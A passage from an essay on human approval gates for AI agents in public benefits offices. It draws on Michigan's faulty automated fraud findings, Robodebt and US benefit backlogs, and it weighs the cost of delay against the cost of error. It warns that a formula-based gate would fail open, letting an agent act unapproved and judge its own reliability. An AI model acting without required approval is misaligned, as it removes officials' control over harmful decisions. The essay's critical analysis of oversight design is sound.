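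In August 2015, after problems, the agency switched off automatic decisions. It later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part and found that 44% were wrong. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The 44% error rate is the more relevant of the two for an office that relies on human approval. Staff may have handled different cases from the software, so the gap between the rates does not measure how much staff helped. But an error rate that high suggests that many employees accepted the system's findings. An official who confirms that no questionnaire came back has only very weak evidence of fraud.

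Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, also made people disprove a debt. It compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records. If a recipient did not respond, or could not find old payslips, the system spread her annual income evenly over the year. Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have been working while she claimed, and the system calculates a debt she does not owe.

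The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people under the scheme until a court ruled it illegal, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. A royal commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides. In 2020 the government reached a settlement with 400,000 people that included more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts and A$112 million in compensation. It later agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total cost to A$2.4 billion. TRT World also reports that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the refunds and probably includes debts that the government claimed but never collected.

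A reviewer's silence and a citizen's silence need separate rules. If a reviewer does not respond, the office has made no decision. A citizen who does not respond may have nothing to say, or she may have moved, misunderstood the letter or been in hospital. The gate only passes the agent's interpretation of her silence to an official.

In the benefits example, the proposed suspension is based entirely on the man's failure to return a form. Before an agent proposes any adverse step for that reason, it should confirm that the letter went to his current address, and staff or software should have tried to reach him a second way. The proposal should also state what else the office knows apart from the missing reply. If it knows nothing else, the office can justify at most a suspension it can quickly reverse, not a finding of fraud.

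### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake

An office can make a rough estimate of how long a step is worth delaying for review:

```
cost of acting without review = chance of error × harm if wrong
cost of waiting               = harm per day × days
```

Suppose a proposal has a 9% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost €5,000, and each day of delay costs €50. Acting without review has an expected cost of 0.09 × €5,000 = €450. Waiting nine days costs the same. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

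| Step | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Harm per day of waiting | Costs are equal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9% | €5,000 | €50 | 9 days |
| Emergency payment of €200 | 9% | €200 | €40 | Half a day |
| Suspension of €800 a month | 9% | €5,000, if the claimant loses his home | €27 in possible overpayment | 17 days |

The agent is equally reliable for all three kinds of proposal, but an emergency payment should wait only a few hours for an official's approval, while it is worth waiting more than two weeks for approval of a suspension. A single time limit for every kind of proposal would therefore be a mistake.

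The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she misses some, the review justifies a shorter delay. In the first example, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents only €270 of the expected €450 loss, and the cost of waiting reaches that amount after 5.4 days.

The formula cannot account for some important things. A claimant with a right to a hearing keeps that right even if the hearing has become too expensive by the tenth day. A figure of €5,000 also doesn't capture the loss of a home, because a later payment cannot undo it.

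An average can also obscure a large loss to one person. If nine claimants each lose €5 a day and a tenth loses €455, the average is €50, and the office might let all ten wait nine days. A delayed suspension costs the government a little money, while a wrong one can leave the claimant without his home. Adding these losses together assumes that a euro matters as much to the government as it does to the claimant.

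If the formula were built into the gate, the agent could carry out a step once waiting became more harmful than a mistake. The gate would fail open, letting steps through without approval, from the ninth day, when reviewers are most likely to be absent or overwhelmed. The agent's own estimate of its reliability might determine whether anybody checked its work. Managers would also have less reason to fill a vacant post, because the agent would clear the queue without an official.

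The formula is more useful for decisions that managers make in advance. If 30 proposals are waiting and each costs claimants €50 a day, the backlog costs them €1,500 a day. An extra reviewer who could clear all 30 in a day would be well worth hiring at €300 a day. The same estimates can help managers choose which proposals reviewers see first and which need an interim payment.

### Whether a fail-closed rule denies service by backlog

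A fail-closed rule can deny people a service by making them wait. Arizona shows that this can happen without any AI agent. According to FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, the state dismissed about 160 of its benefits eligibility specialists in summer 2025 and then faced a backlog of food-assistance cases. In December the governor had to find $7.5 million for more staff and overtime.

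KGUN 9's *Grandmother waits months for food assistance amid massive DES delays* describes a Tucson woman raising two grandchildren. She applied to renew her benefits in late October and received her last payment in November. Months later she was still waiting, though nobody had refused her application. Staff told her they were running about 120 days behind, while the agency gave the reporter an average of 33 days. Relatives and a food bank helped feed the family.

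Delays in correcting mistakes cause similar harm. WKMS's *Tennessee is on its way to implementing SNAP improvements* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by people who say the state wrongly denied or cancelled their benefits. Their appeals ran months past the legal limit, and while they waited, some lost their homes or put off medical care.

No approval gate caused these delays, but a gate adds another place where a case can wait, and it depends on the kind of staff that Arizona dismissed. The objection is therefore serious for any gate where the only options are to approve, reject or hold.

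The best reply is that officials can approve reversible interim measures before anyone needs them. The benefits office could adopt a rule like Washington State's for food assistance:

- **Approval.** A named official with power over emergency payments signs the rule, which lapses after six months.
- **Conditions.** The office has confirmed the claimant's identity, she has declared no income, she has received no other payment that month, and her claim has waited two working days.
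- **Amount.** The office pays €200, once per claim.
- **Next step.** Any further payment needs a reviewer who has read the file.

Ordinary software can check all four conditions, so the executor can make the payment without input from the agent. If 9 out of 100 advances go to people who are not eligible, the office pays out €1,800 that it will probably not recover, but the other 91 people can buy food that week.

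The rule departs from the strict propose-only arrangement, because nobody reads the individual file before the office pays. This is much easier to defend for an advance than for a suspension, because a mistaken advance costs the office only €200. An office that makes this exception should record it as an exception, and should never let the agent add conditions or decide who meets them.

Interim measures still fail if each one has to wait for scarce staff. The federal rules let states postpone most checks on urgent food applications, yet Alaska paid only a quarter of them on time. Advances can also delay decisions, because managers may feel less pressure to decide a claim once the claimant has received €200. The office should therefore count the people who have received an advance and are still waiting for a decision.

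Some steps have no safe interim measure. A buyer cannot award a contract provisionally without affecting the losing bidders, and a temporary licence for an unsafe nursery would put children at risk. An existing nursery can keep its old licence during a renewal if inspectors have found no problem, but a new nursery has to wait. In these cases the objection to delay still holds, and the office can answer it only with more reviewers or fewer cases.

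Officials also have to prepare interim measures well before a backlog starts. When Tennessee agreed to state the reason for a rejection in its letters to claimants, it told the court that its contractor would need at least 26 weeks to make the change.
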